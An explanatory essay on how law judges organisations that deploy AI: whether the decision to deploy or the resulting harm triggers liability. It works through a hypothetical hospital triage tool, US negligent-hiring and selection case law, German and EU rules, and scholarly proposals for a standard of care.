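# Judging AI Deployment by the Decision to Deploy or by the Harm It Causes

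## What is the difference between judging the decision and judging the harm?

The law can hold an organisation to account for its use of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Under a choice-based standard, a court or regulator asks whether using this AI system for this task was appropriate, given what the organisation knew or should have known at the time. Under a harm-based standard, it asks whether the use caused harm, regardless of how sound the decision to use the system was. Existing law contains both standards, and a hospital can meet one and fail the other when using the same software.

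Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. A provider, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and the firm behind the software is the provider. A hospital that commissions its own software and runs it under its own name is both. The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use and conditions specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The deployer decides whether to use the system, and on whom.

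### A hospital and a triage tool

A hypothetical hospital triages 10,000 patients a year, sorting them by urgency as they arrive. Its nurses now miss a serious illness in 1.0% of patients, or 100 a year. An AI tool would miss a serious illness in 1.2%, or 120 a year. If each miss causes $50,000 of harm, the expected harm per patient (the chance of a miss multiplied by the harm it causes) is $500 with the nurses and $600 with the tool.

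The tool is therefore worse at triage than the nurses, by 100 dollars a patient or a million dollars a year. The hospital and its patients are still better off overall if the tool frees nursing time worth more than 100 dollars a patient, and worse off if that time is worth less. Here the hospital should compare the tool with its nurses. A different comparison, such as with an overstretched department that has nobody at the desk, would change the answer.

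### The four elements of negligence

A patient who wants to complain about the hospital's choice will usually turn to tort law, the branch of private law that "enables the victim of a wrong to seek a remedy" (*Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). The remedy is normally money. Negligence, the careless injury of one person by another, produces more litigation than any other tort. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning lists its four elements as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal connection and actual damage. The plaintiff, who is the injured person, must show that each element is more probable than not.

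Duty is seldom hard to establish against a hospital, which owes its patients reasonable care. Breach means falling short of that care, and courts judge it by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant did their best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rewritten entry under the same title recounts the leading case. A farmer heard that his haystack might catch fire and tried in good faith to reduce the danger, but he increased it, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable.

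One common test of reasonable care is the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives it as B < P × L, meaning that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the triage example, the precaution is keeping the nurses at the desk. Its burden is the nursing time the hospital would have saved, and it avoids an expected harm of 100 dollars a patient. A hospital that switches to the tool to save 30 dollars a patient fails the test, and one that saves 150 passes. The result doesn't depend on what later happened to any particular patient. Many tort theorists dislike the formula because it treats a reasonable person as one who merely adds up costs and benefits. Real courts will also rarely have figures this clean. But both critics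 and defenders of the formula judge breach by how the defendant behaved before the harm.

Liability for negligence requires that the breach caused the injury. Under the usual test, but-for causation, this is true if the plaintiff would have escaped the harm had the defendant acted properly. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, gives the example of a surgeon who is not liable for operating negligently on a patient because the patient would have died even with competent surgery.

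The same test is hard for triage patients to meet. A patient whose illness the tool missed must show that the nurses would have caught it, and the yearly totals cannot establish that. If the tool misses the same 100 people the nurses would have missed, plus 20 more, only those 20 were injured because of the switch. A patient picked at random from the 120 has a one-in-six chance of being among them, far below the better-than-even probability that courts traditionally require. If the tool and the nurses instead miss entirely different people, the nurses would have caught all 120, and the tool catches 100 whom the nurses would have missed. The error rates are the same in both cases, but the second produces six times as many valid claims.

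Some scholars split causation in two and count five elements, as the UBC Wiki notes, because courts also refuse liability where the link between carelessness and harm is a coincidence. Shavell mentions a speeding bus that was hit by a falling tree. The passengers would have been safe if the driver had kept to the speed limit, because the bus would have been elsewhere when the tree fell, but the bus company was not liable.

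The last element of negligence is damage. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* observes that people are careless all the time, but a defendant becomes liable only when the plaintiff proves every element, including injury. This requirement that harm occur before liability is the harm trigger.

### Strict and vicarious liability

For a few activities, the law holds people liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The Stanford entry of 2003 contrasts a driver with someone who blasts with dynamite. The driver has a duty not to injure people by driving negligently, while the blaster has a duty not to injure people by blasting, and breaches it whenever a blast hurts someone. Shavell describes this strict liability as reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities. A court that applied it to the triage tool would need to know whether the tool's use harmed the patient and how badly,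 but not what the hospital saved or which studies its managers read.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for a wrong that another, typically an employee, committed while acting for it. If a triage nurse carelessly sends a man with chest pains to the back of the queue, the hospital pays for any resulting harm. The court examines the nurse's conduct, but not whether the hospital was wise to hire her. Shavell's two reasons for the rule are that the employer often knows more than the employee about how to reduce the risk, and that it has the money to pay when the employee does not.

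### Acting before the accident or after it

Tort liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, while regulation restricts in advance what people may do, as when the state requires factories to fit smoke arrestors. The AI Act is regulation of this kind. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so its duties can apply to a deployer whose system has never harmed anyone.

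Neither approach is always better. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that affect the choice: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability has an advantage on cost, since courts spend nothing until someone is hurt. Regulation does better where victims cannot trace their injuries, as may happen to a triage patient who never learns that software ranked her. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that using both is generally an advantage.

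The two approaches overlap somewhat. A court can sometimes issue an injunction, an order to stop a dangerous activity, before anyone is injured. Actual harm also matters under the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning those intended for a listed use that carries extra duties, must report serious incidents to the authorities.

### Two questions that run together

Whether a court or regulator examines the decision to use AI or the result is a separate question from whether anyone has to be hurt before the law can act. Judging decisions therefore doesn't have to mean acting early, and judging harm doesn't have to mean acting late. Each question has two answers, which gives four combinations.

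| | Harm must occur first | No harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| **The law judges the decision or the use** | Negligent selection | EU AI Act |
| **The law does not judge the decision** | Strict liability and vicarious liability | A flat charge on every use |

Negligent selection is liability for harm that results from carelessly choosing an unfit person, contractor or tool for a task. Courts judge the choice, but only after it has caused harm. Ordinary negligence falls in the same category when the complaint is that the deployer should not have used the system at all. *The diligent use of AI systems*, Herbosch's article mainly about Belgian law, treats diligence in using an AI system as a legal question in its own right. A user who was not diligent may be liable for the resulting damage.

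The AI Act applies before anyone is injured, but mostly by category. Lawmakers decided in advance which purposes call for heavier duties, so the judgement depends more on the kind of use than on a particular hospital's reasoning.

The flat charge is the least familiar of the four. Economists have long discussed corrective taxes, under which a party pays the state the expected harm of its actions. In Shavell's example, a firm that releases pollution with a 1% chance of causing a million dollars of damage would pay 10,000 dollars whether or not the damage followed. A version for AI would charge a hospital the same sum for every patient the tool triages, including those who went home well. A hospital with excellent reasons for using the tool would pay as much as one with none. Governments seldom use such taxes compared with liability and regulation, but the taxes show that a legislature can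 drop the harm trigger without reviewing anyone's decisions.

Separating the two matters also helps in understanding complaints about the law. The objection that negligence law lets careless hospitals avoid liability when their carelessness happens to hurt no one is about the harm trigger, while the objection that strict liability makes careful hospitals pay is about what the court examines. A reform that resolves the first objection may not address the second.

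### Four versions of the same hospital

The triage tool has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the decision to deploy it was sound and whether a patient was harmed. We assume that a nurse would have caught any illness the tool missed, so causation is not in dispute.

A sound decision to deploy can still end in harm. Suppose a hospital has checked the error rates of a triage tool that frees nursing time worth 150 dollars a patient, and the tool sends a woman with sepsis to the waiting room. Strict liability would hold the hospital liable, while a choice-based standard would leave the woman to bear her own loss. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) expects this to become common. He argues that AI may reduce the overall number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to recover in negligence, because errors become a statistical certainty of the technology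 rather than anyone's fault. For someone who thinks tort law exists mainly to compensate the injured, this is a serious objection to judging the decision alone.

In the reverse case, the hospital deploys the tool, which saves 30 dollars a patient, without ever looking at the error rates. The managers drop it after 50 patients, none of whom it missed. At a miss rate of 1.2%, the chance of no misses in 50 patients is about 55%. With the nurses it would be about 61%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the decision was good. The hospital can't be held liable for negligent selection or under strict liability, because there is no injured patient to bring a claim. The hospital would be at fault only under a choice-based rule that doesn't require harm.

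The two standards give the same result in the remaining two versions. A sound decision that hurts nobody is not blamed under either, though a flat charge would still be due. When a poor decision injures a patient, the hospital is liable under both, so someone who saw only such cases could not tell which standard the court was applying.

### The decision to use AI and the way staff run it

A court may also examine what happened after the decision, which is a separate question from both the decision and the harm. Htin describes negligence as the backstop for "operational failures and the improper deployment of otherwise functional systems", which are two separate faults. The EU's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies drew a similar distinction in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the group recommended that operators of AI have duties to choose the right system for the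 task, to monitor it and to maintain it.

Suppose the hospital's decision was sound in January. In March it changes its intake form, nobody checks the tool against the new form, and the miss rate climbs from 1.2% to 2%. The expected harm per patient is now 1,000 dollars. A patient injured in April has a complaint about maintenance, even though the January decision was sound. Similarly, under Htin's proposed standard, a hospital would be liable if it gave staff no simulation training for cases where a diagnostic tool reports findings that aren't there or shows bias, even if the tool was good. Careful monitoring also does not make a poor deployment decision sound.

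The decision and the harm can't always be judged separately. A hospital that buys a tool with no budget for monitoring has made a worse decision than one that buys the same tool with a budget, so some operational failures begin with the decision to buy. Continuing to use the tool is also a kind of decision, and once a manager has the April figures, the hospital is making it with new knowledge.

Who a court blames can depend on whether it examines the decision to deploy a system or only the events that led directly to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Although the driver appeared careless, Htin argues that people who passively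 watch a mostly reliable machine predictably lose attention, so the company had given the driver a task that humans do badly. On that reading, much of the fault lay in the decision to rely on a lone human monitor, which an inquiry confined to the driver's behaviour that night would miss.

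## How does the law judge the choice of a person for a job?

In American law, an injured person can sue someone for carelessly choosing or trusting the person who caused the injury. If an employer hires a dangerous driver, the claim is negligent hiring. If a farm picks a careless haulier, it is negligent selection of a contractor, and if a parent lends the car to a reckless teenager, it is negligent entrustment. Each follows the ordinary pattern of negligence, with the careless choice as the breach of duty.

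### Hiring an employee

Under the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Van Horne v. Muller* (1998), a plaintiff in a negligent hiring case must prove that the employee had a particular unfitness for the position that made him a danger to other people, that the employer knew or should have known this when it hired him, and that the unfitness caused the injury. Because "should have known" is enough, the claim also covers employers that never checked. If an employer learns of the problem later and keeps the employee anyway, the same test applies at that point, and lawyers call the claim negligent retention.

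Many of the cases concern jobs that give an employee access to people who can't easily protect themselves. In *Ponticas v. KMS Investments*, which reached the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1983, a jury had found the owner and operator of an apartment complex negligent for hiring a resident manager who later sexually assaulted a tenant. In an Illinois case, a security guard let himself into a woman's apartment with a passkey from his employer and attacked her.

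*Malorney v. B&L Motor Freight*, an Illinois decision of 1986, shows how the elements fit together. A truck driver raped and beat the plaintiff. When the company hired him, he already had a record of violent sex crimes, including the rape of two teenagers while he was driving a truck for another firm. The plaintiff's case was that a reasonable check would have revealed this record, and that the tendency it revealed led to the attack. The first claim is open to argument, because a haulier might reasonably check only an applicant's driving offences. The second is unusually clear, since the driver had already committed the same crime in the same kind of job.

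### The unfitness must match the harm

Plaintiffs often fail at the second step. In *Giraldi*, another Illinois case, a school bus driver sexually abused a student, and the student's side sued the school district for hiring him. His work history showed only that he tended to run late. The appellate court found no "factual or logical relationship" between lateness and assault, so the district was not liable for negligent hiring even if it had been careless to employ a habitually late driver.

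The district's carelessness passes the but-for test, because if it had turned the man down for his lateness, he would not have been on the bus and the student would not have been injured. But as with the speeding bus and the falling tree, the fault led to the injury only by coincidence. If a coincidental link were enough for liability, any defect in a hiring file would make the employer answerable for everything the employee later did.

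The law is less settled on how closely an employee's past conduct must match the later harm. Keith Van Horne, a former football player, sued a Chicago radio station after its host, Matthew "Mancow" Muller, told listeners that Van Horne had threatened and assaulted him. Van Horne said the story was false and the station should have foreseen it from Muller's past. Muller had blocked a San Francisco bridge so that his sidekick could have a haircut, and had sent listeners storming into a university library by announcing that a book there contained $500. He had also falsely announced that the Golden Gate Bridge toll had risen from $3 to $5, and many drivers overpaid.

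The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the hiring and retention claims because outrageous conduct did not show a tendency to make false and damaging statements about people. This was a close call, because the toll announcement was at least a false statement on air. The judges acknowledged reading the requirement narrowly to protect free speech, so the case is a poor guide to how they would treat the hiring of a driver or a nurse.

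A Missouri case is harder to accept. According to *Reed v. Kelly*, a later decision from that state, a landlord's employee abducted, assaulted and murdered a tenant's child. The employee had a pending charge for petty larceny, a conviction for illegally dumping rubbish and a dropped charge of child abuse. The courts held that this history did not show a dangerous tendency of the relevant kind. Larceny and dumping plainly don't predict murder, but a child abuse charge is much closer to what happened, and the result seems to depend on how much weight an employer should give to a dropped charge.

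### Choosing a contractor

A firm that hires an independent contractor, an outside business that controls how it does its own work, is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, but it can be liable for choosing the contractor badly. The usual statement of this rule is section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often adopt. Under section 411, a hirer is liable for physical harm caused by its failure to use reasonable care to employ "a competent and careful contractor". The section covers work that is risky unless done skilfully and carefully, and work that fulfils a duty the hirer owes to others.

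The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised the claim in *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), as most states already had. It relied partly on an earlier decision that allowed patients to sue hospitals for carelessly granting doctors the right to practise there. The court said that a hirer must check more carefully when the work is more dangerous or needs more skill. For simple, low-risk work, the hirer may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that needs special skill, the hirer may have to go to considerable trouble to investigate the contractor.

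The Hand formula gives a similar answer. Suppose a firm can check a haulier's record for $50. One haulier in 100 has a dangerous record, and using such a haulier adds a 5% chance of a crash that costs $500,000. The check avoids an expected harm of $250 (0.01 × 0.05 × 500,000), so skipping it is negligent. If the crash would cost $5,000, the check avoids only $2.50 and the firm can reasonably skip it.

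In *Alonzo*, Menholt Farms, a large grower in Minnesota, needed trucks around the clock to bring in its sugar beets before they froze. It hired a neighbouring farm, Braaten Farms; the two owners had known each other for many years. Braaten Farms employed a driver, Alberto Lopez, without an application form, an interview or any check of his driving record. Its owner had only looked at Lopez's licence from a foot away. Shortly after six one morning in October 2018, near the end of an all-night shift, Lopez crossed the centre line and hit Pedro Alonzo's truck, seriously injuring him. Lopez had a suspended licence, several convictions for driving while impaired and recent speeding offences. Menholt said he would not have wanted Lopez hauling his beets had he known about this record.

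Alonzo and his wife sued Menholt Farms for its choice of Braaten Farms. The first causal step therefore depended on whether a reasonable grower would have asked how its haulier screened drivers, and only indirectly on Lopez. The trial judge thought this was "one step too far removed" and dismissed the claim. The court of appeals held that Menholt Farms had no duty to inquire, because the work needed no special skill and it had no reason to doubt Braaten Farms. One appeal judge disagreed on this point. She thought a jury could find that driving a large truck on public roads is dangerous unless done with skill and care, and that Menholt Farms had relied on a personal friendship instead of evidence. The Supreme Court split evenly on whether the case should go to a jury, which left Menholt Farms' victory in place.

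The Alonzos would also have had to prove the second step. Under the Restatement's commentary, a hirer who picks an unskilled but attentive contractor is liable for harm caused by lack of skill, but not for harm caused by a moment's inattention. The accident report did not record alcohol or drugs, and it listed speeding as "unknown". If Lopez drifted across the line because he was tired, his impaired-driving convictions might have had nothing to do with the crash. Menholt Farms could have argued that a driver with a clean record might have done the same after a night of driving.

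In May 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against a freight broker. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026) describes the case, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, in which a truck driver was injured when another truck struck his. He sued the broker that had arranged the other truck's shipment, alleging that it knew the haulier had a poor federal safety rating. Lower courts had thrown out the claim on the ground that a federal transport statute displaced it, but the justices unanimously disagreed, citing section 411. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable under state negligence law* (2026) notes that brokers had used the statute to defeat claims about how they selected hauliers. The justices did not decide whether this broker was careless. If the allegation is true, the driver's first step is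 easier than the Alonzos', because the broker already had the warning and did not need to investigate.

### Lending someone a car

Negligent entrustment applies to a person who hands over a dangerous object, most often a car. Under section 390 of the Restatement, the supplier is liable for resulting physical harm if he knows or has reason to know that the recipient, because of youth, inexperience or some other cause, is likely to use the object in an unreasonably risky way. The rule applies even when no job is involved.

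In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court applied the rule to a woman who had paid for her grandnephew's car, knowing that he had no licence and had failed the driving test several times. He later injured the plaintiff in a crash. Her knowledge was enough to establish the first causal step, and the second was whether his poor driving caused the crash.

Negligent entrustment requires slightly different knowledge from negligent hiring. "Reason to know" means that the supplier already has facts from which a sensible person would see the danger. "Should have known" can also cover facts that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. A man who lends his car to an apparently sober friend doesn't have to look up her convictions, but a firm that hires her to drive a school bus probably does.

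### Fault in choosing, with the burden reversed

Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, the code-based legal systems that draw on Roman law, have long called the careless choice of a person for a job *culpa in eligendo*, or fault in choosing. They distinguish it from *culpa in vigilando*, or fault in supervising. American plaintiffs normally have to prove either kind of fault, whereas German law presumes it.

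Under section 831 of the German Civil Code (*BGB*), a principal that "uses another person to perform a task" must pay for damage that person unlawfully causes to a third party while carrying out the task. The principal escapes liability if it proves that it took reasonable care in selecting the person, and also in supervising the work and supplying equipment where those were its responsibility, or that the damage would have happened even with that care. The injured person therefore doesn't have to show what a proper check would have revealed, or that the revealed defect caused the harm.

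This makes the most difference when the employer has kept no records. If someone in Alonzo's position sued Lopez's own employer, Braaten Farms, under section 831, the company would have to prove that it chose Lopez carefully. It would have little evidence, because there was no application, interview or record check. Its better defence would be that a carefully chosen driver would also have crossed the line. An American plaintiff bringing a hiring claim on the same facts would have to prove that a carefully chosen driver would not have crossed it.

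Liability under section 831 still depends on the employer's decision, because an employer that can prove it took care pays nothing. German courts and lawyers have found this unsatisfactory, partly because a large company could defend itself by showing that it had carefully chosen the manager who did the hiring. Injured people therefore often sue in contract where they can. Under section 278 of the same code, a party to a contract is liable for the faults of the people it uses to perform the contract, and careful selection is no defence. Section 831 generally doesn't apply to independent contractors, since it covers people who work under the principal's instructions.

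French law, by contrast, gave employers no defence that they had chosen a worker carefully. Robert Joseph Pothier, an eighteenth-century French jurist, justified this by arguing that masters who must pay regardless will take care to employ only good servants.

### When the employer pays anyway

American courts call an employer's vicarious liability *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The plaintiff has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee and that the injury occurred within the scope of the job. The employer cannot avoid this liability by showing that it hired carefully.

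The Iowa Supreme Court's *Baldwin v. Central Iowa Hospital Corp* (2026) dealt with what happens when a plaintiff makes both claims. Garrett Baldwin was on continuous dialysis in a critical care unit. According to his widow's evidence, his nurse had fastened the tubing to the bed rail without slack. When she repositioned him, the catheter came out of his neck, air entered the line and his heart stopped. He died twelve days later, and the two sides disputed the cause. His widow sued the hospital for the nurse's negligence and for keeping the nurse on its staff. About two years earlier, the nurse had been involved in another patient's death after a feeding tube was misplaced.

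The hospital agreed to pay for any negligence by the nurse, and the court then barred the retention claim. The court was following the McHaffie rule, named after *McHaffie v. Bunch*, a 1995 Missouri decision about a highway crash. Under this rule, once an employer admits vicarious liability, the plaintiff can't also sue the employer for careless hiring, retention or supervision. California, Indiana and several other states have similar rules. The Colorado Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2017, but the state's legislature overrode it in 2021.

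The main argument for the rule is that the hiring claim would not increase the plaintiff's damages. The plaintiff has to prove that the employee did wrong under either claim, and the employer has already agreed to pay for all the damage attributable to that wrong. The hiring claim would mostly put the employee's past before the jury, who might infer that a nurse who was careless before was careless this time. HRD's *Iowa Supreme Court bars negligent retention claims when vicarious liability is conceded* (2026), a trade-press report, points out that employers can now keep disciplinary files out of a trial by conceding early. Ribaudo, writing in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal*, observes that trucking carriers typically make the admission because they give up little by it, since drivers are nearly always on the job when they crash.

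Courts in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee and elsewhere reject the rule. They regard careless hiring as the employer's own wrong, and they trust trial judges to exclude unfair evidence and prevent double payment. They also question the claim that the employer always owes the same amount with or without the hiring claim. Suppose a car driver and a truck driver cause a crash that injures a passenger, with damages of $1 million, in a state where each party pays only for its share of the fault. A jury that hears everything assigns 50% to the car driver, 20% to the truck driver and 30% to the trucking company for hiring him. The company pays $500,000, which covers the truck driver's share and its own. If the judge bars the hiring claim and the jury keeps the two drivers' fault in the same 50-to-20 ratio, the truck driver's share becomes two-sevenths, and the company pays about $286,000.

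The Iowa Supreme Court reasons that an employer and its employee count as one party, so the employer has no separate share of fault. But this assumes that a careless hire adds nothing to the blame for a crash, which the other courts deny. The argument that a careless hiring claim is redundant is strongest where the employee was the only person at fault.

### Where the choice still decides the case

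Outside the McHaffie situation, the selection claim can be the injured person's only way to hold the party that made the choice liable. The Alonzos first argued that Lopez was really an employee or agent of Menholt Farms, which would have made Menholt vicariously liable, but they later dropped the argument. Since Braaten Farms was an independent contractor, their case against Menholt then depended entirely on how it had chosen Braaten as its haulier.

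The same can happen when an employee does something outside the job. In *Godar v. Edwards*, a 1999 Iowa case, a former student alleged that a school district's curriculum director had sexually abused him. The court held that any abuse fell outside the scope of the director's employment, so the district was not vicariously liable. It recognised negligent hiring as a separate claim, but the student lost that too, because he lacked evidence that the district knew or should have known of the danger. Judged on its decision, the district owed the student nothing, whereas a rule based purely on harm might have compensated him.

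Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, are the other exception. An employer who must pay for an employee's carelessness doesn't necessarily deserve punishment, so the plaintiff needs evidence about the employer's own conduct. Several states that follow the McHaffie rule therefore let a hiring claim go ahead if it could support punitive damages. The Iowa court in *Baldwin* did not decide whether to allow this, because it found the widow's evidence too weak to show that the hospital had acted with malice in keeping a licensed nurse. Her expert had called the nurse's earlier conduct reckless and said the hospital should have dismissed her. The state nursing board disciplined the nurse over the earlier death only in February 2024, almost three years after Baldwin's accident, so the hospital could not have relied on the board's finding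 when it kept her on.

### Careless hires who hurt nobody

An employer isn't liable under any of these claims for a careless choice alone. The Restatement's commentary limits a hirer's liability to physical harm that the careless selection caused. In Iowa, the plaintiff in a hiring case must also prove that the employee committed a wrong, so the claim fails if the badly chosen employee behaved properly, even if someone was injured.

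Lopez had worked for Braaten Farms for at least a few harvests before the crash, and Menholt Farms had never asked about Braaten's drivers. If he had stayed in his lane that morning, nobody could have sued either farm over how it chose, though their methods would have been just as poor. The trial judge counted it in Menholt Farms' favour that the relationship had lasted "several years without issue". But like the triage tool's 50 patients without a miss, a few harvests without a crash are weak evidence of a careful choice.

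## When is it negligent to choose an AI system for a task?

A hospital that uses software for triage makes the same kind of choice as a farm that hires a haulier. Each decides who or what will do a job, and a bad choice can harm other people. Courts have ruled on few decisions to use AI systems, so most of the guidance comes from scholars and expert bodies who have tried to apply the older rules to AI.

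In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the problem that much of the law depends on intent, which AI programs lack, so a person who acts through software might escape liability. They propose holding people who use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, whatever those people intended. They compare a program to an agent who acts for a principal. A principal can't get out of a contract by pleading ignorance of what the agent was doing, and can be liable for training or supervising the agent badly. On this view, regulating AI means regulating the risks that people and organisations create with it, "including their choices to use AI in the first place". They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

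So the hospital can't blame the software, but this doesn't tell us when its choice to use it was unreasonable. Ayres and Balkin come closest to answering this in an example about defamation. They thought in 2024 that nobody could reasonably publish a language model's accusations about a person without checking them, but that this might change once models rarely invented facts. Whether such reliance is careless could therefore depend on how reliable models are at the time.

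The EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies argues in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that operators have a duty to choose a system that suits both the task and their own skills. A system that a large teaching hospital can run safely may be wrong for a rural clinic with no technical staff. The group also gives the example of a retailer that keeps delivering by drone through a foreseeable storm until the wind brings a drone down on a passer-by. The drones may have been a good choice on other days, so a deployer has to decide when to use a system as well as which one to buy.

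### When is a risk abnormal?

Herbosch offers the most detailed test. In Belgian tort law, a user is careless only if the risk they take is abnormal. Foreseeing possible harm is not enough, because every activity carries some risk and every AI system makes some errors, so a rule against all foreseeable risk would forbid everything. Using a system to cause damage, or ignoring its user guidelines without taking any safety measures, is clearly careless. In other cases, Herbosch considers the user's expertise, the context, the available precautions and how well people do the same task.

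A court compares the user with a careful person of similar expertise. If a lawyer blindly trusts software to review a company's documents before a takeover, the court compares them with a careful lawyer. Experience with AI also counts, because a programmer knows better than most people how such systems go wrong. A hospital with doctors and a technical department would face a stricter standard than a patient who tries a symptom checker at home.

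A risk can be normal in one context and abnormal in another. Herbosch contrasts a self-driving car, which may hit an object that appears out of nowhere, with a robot vacuum cleaner that runs into people at high speed. Similarly, some missed illnesses are normal at a busy triage desk, but the same error rate would be abnormal in a system that matched blood types before transfusions.

Herbosch uses the Hand formula to assess precautions, but he doesn't think cost should be the only factor. Injuries to people weigh more than damage to property, and a wealthy business should do more than an amateur. A lawyer who doesn't fully check a document tool's output is therefore taking a more acceptable risk than a doctor who doesn't check a system's reading of a brain scan. A user should prefer the more accurate system if one is available. If a safer way of using a system has no significant disadvantage,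 only the safer way is diligent.

This last point could decide a triage case. Suppose the tool's 120 misses include 50 of the 1,000 patients who speak little English, or 5%, and 70 of the other 9,000, or about 0.8%. The nurses miss 1% of both groups. If the hospital leaves the 1,000 to its nurses and uses the tool for everyone else, the total falls to 80 misses a year, fewer than the 100 the nurses would miss if they saw everyone. At $150 of nursing time per patient, this precaution costs $150,000 and avoids 40 misses worth $2 million. A hospital that used the tool on everybody would be careless, even though the tool's average miss rate might look tolerable.

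Finally, Herbosch would compare a person using the system with a person doing the task alone or with human help. Delegating a task to someone with enough expertise is generally diligent, and he argues that delegating it to a system that outperforms the average qualified person may be equally diligent. He treats this as evidence of care but not a guarantee, since a good system can still be used badly. He also doesn't say that using a system that does worse than people is always careless. In the triage figures, the tool does slightly worse than the nurses, but whether using it is negligent still depends on what the nurses' time is worth.

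The weak point of the test is the word "abnormal". Herbosch sets no threshold, and the four considerations can support different conclusions, so two courts could reach different results about the same hospital. Courts can also disagree in this way when they apply the general standard of reasonable care.

### What should the system be compared with?

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies debated what a court should compare a system against and reached no final conclusion. The approach it found most convincing starts with the standard for human workers, then switches to comparable technology on the market once a technology prevents harm better than people do. For example, if a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, something has plainly gone wrong. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, a court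 would ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask whether the hospital should have bought a better X-ray machine.

Choosing a tool that is safer than the nurses can still be careless if a better tool is available. Suppose the triage tool missed 0.9% of patients, fewer than the nurses did, and a rival product missed 0.5% but cost $40 more per patient. The expected harm is $450 per patient with the first tool and $250 with the rival. By choosing the first tool, the hospital saves $40 per patient but accepts $200 more in expected harm, so it fails the Hand formula even though its patients are safer than they were with the nurses. By the same arithmetic, a hospital might be careless to keep using nurses for triage, though that is more contested.

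The right comparison also usually includes a person and a machine working together. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out that people and AI systems fail in different situations. An AI driver may have fewer accidents than a person among familiar road signs, but a person who meets an unknown sign in a foreign country can stop and ask a pedestrian. Combining the two can create new problems, because people sometimes rely on a system too much or too little. A hospital that buys triage software because it was accurate in a laboratory knows little about how accurate its nurses will be when they use it.

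### Errors that nobody at the desk can see

This assumes that a deployer can estimate the risk. Selbst argues that users are badly placed to foresee AI errors, because these tools are often most useful where they find patterns that people can't. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made an excellent move against the champion Lee Sedol that one expert took for a mistake. Similarly, a nurse who sees an odd triage recommendation can't easily tell whether the tool has found a real pattern or made an error.

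Selbst accepts that the harm is foreseeable in the usual legal senses, since the likely victims are patients and the likely injuries are those that follow from bad triage. But nobody can foresee which recommendation will be wrong. He concludes that if using the tool was reasonable in the first place, a court can only hold the user liable for every error or for none, and he expects courts to choose none.

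*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. When a deployer adopts a system, it knows that the system will sometimes be wrong and roughly what the mistakes will do. Doctors know that they can't save every patient, and courts still decide whether a doctor took an unreasonable risk.

The two positions are closer than they look. Selbst writes about the person deciding whether to accept a single recommendation, and his conclusion depends on the use being reasonable. Herbosch's argument applies most strongly to the managers who installed the tool. If both are right, a nurse will seldom be at fault for following a recommendation, and most of the negligence claim will depend on the managers' decision to install the tool.

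Telling staff to catch the errors doesn't solve this. Selbst describes software that warns doctors about drug interactions so often that they stop paying attention, known as alert fatigue, while recording each warning they ignore. A court could require extraordinary attention from the doctor, which would discourage use of the software, or only what an average doctor can manage, which would leave more patients uncompensated. It could also consider whether the hospital was negligent in buying a system that gives more warnings than anyone can read.

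### How far is software like an employee?

The law of negligent hiring fits AI in outline, but several differences affect what a careful deployer should do.

A hospital can test software on thousands of past cases before buying it, whereas employers can seldom measure how often an applicant will make mistakes, so they check licences and references. Herbosch therefore regards AI errors as easier to quantify than human ones, though a system's performance may change over time. "Should have known" is a more demanding standard for choosing software than for hiring people, because the hospital could have checked the software's error rate.

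It still has to pick the right measure. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 triage patients are seriously ill. The nurses miss 100 of them, so their recall, the share of ill patients they catch, is 90%, compared with 88% for the tool. Precision is the share of patients marked urgent who really are ill. If the nurses mark 1,500 people urgent, their precision is 60%, and if the tool marks 2,200, its precision is 40%. A provider could raise the tool's recall by having it mark more people urgent, but if it marked nearly everyone urgent, the desk would barely be sorting patients. In his later article, Herbosch notes that there is no single measure of accuracy and that organisations often don't record how well their own people perform. The hospital may have exact figures for the tool but none for its nurses.

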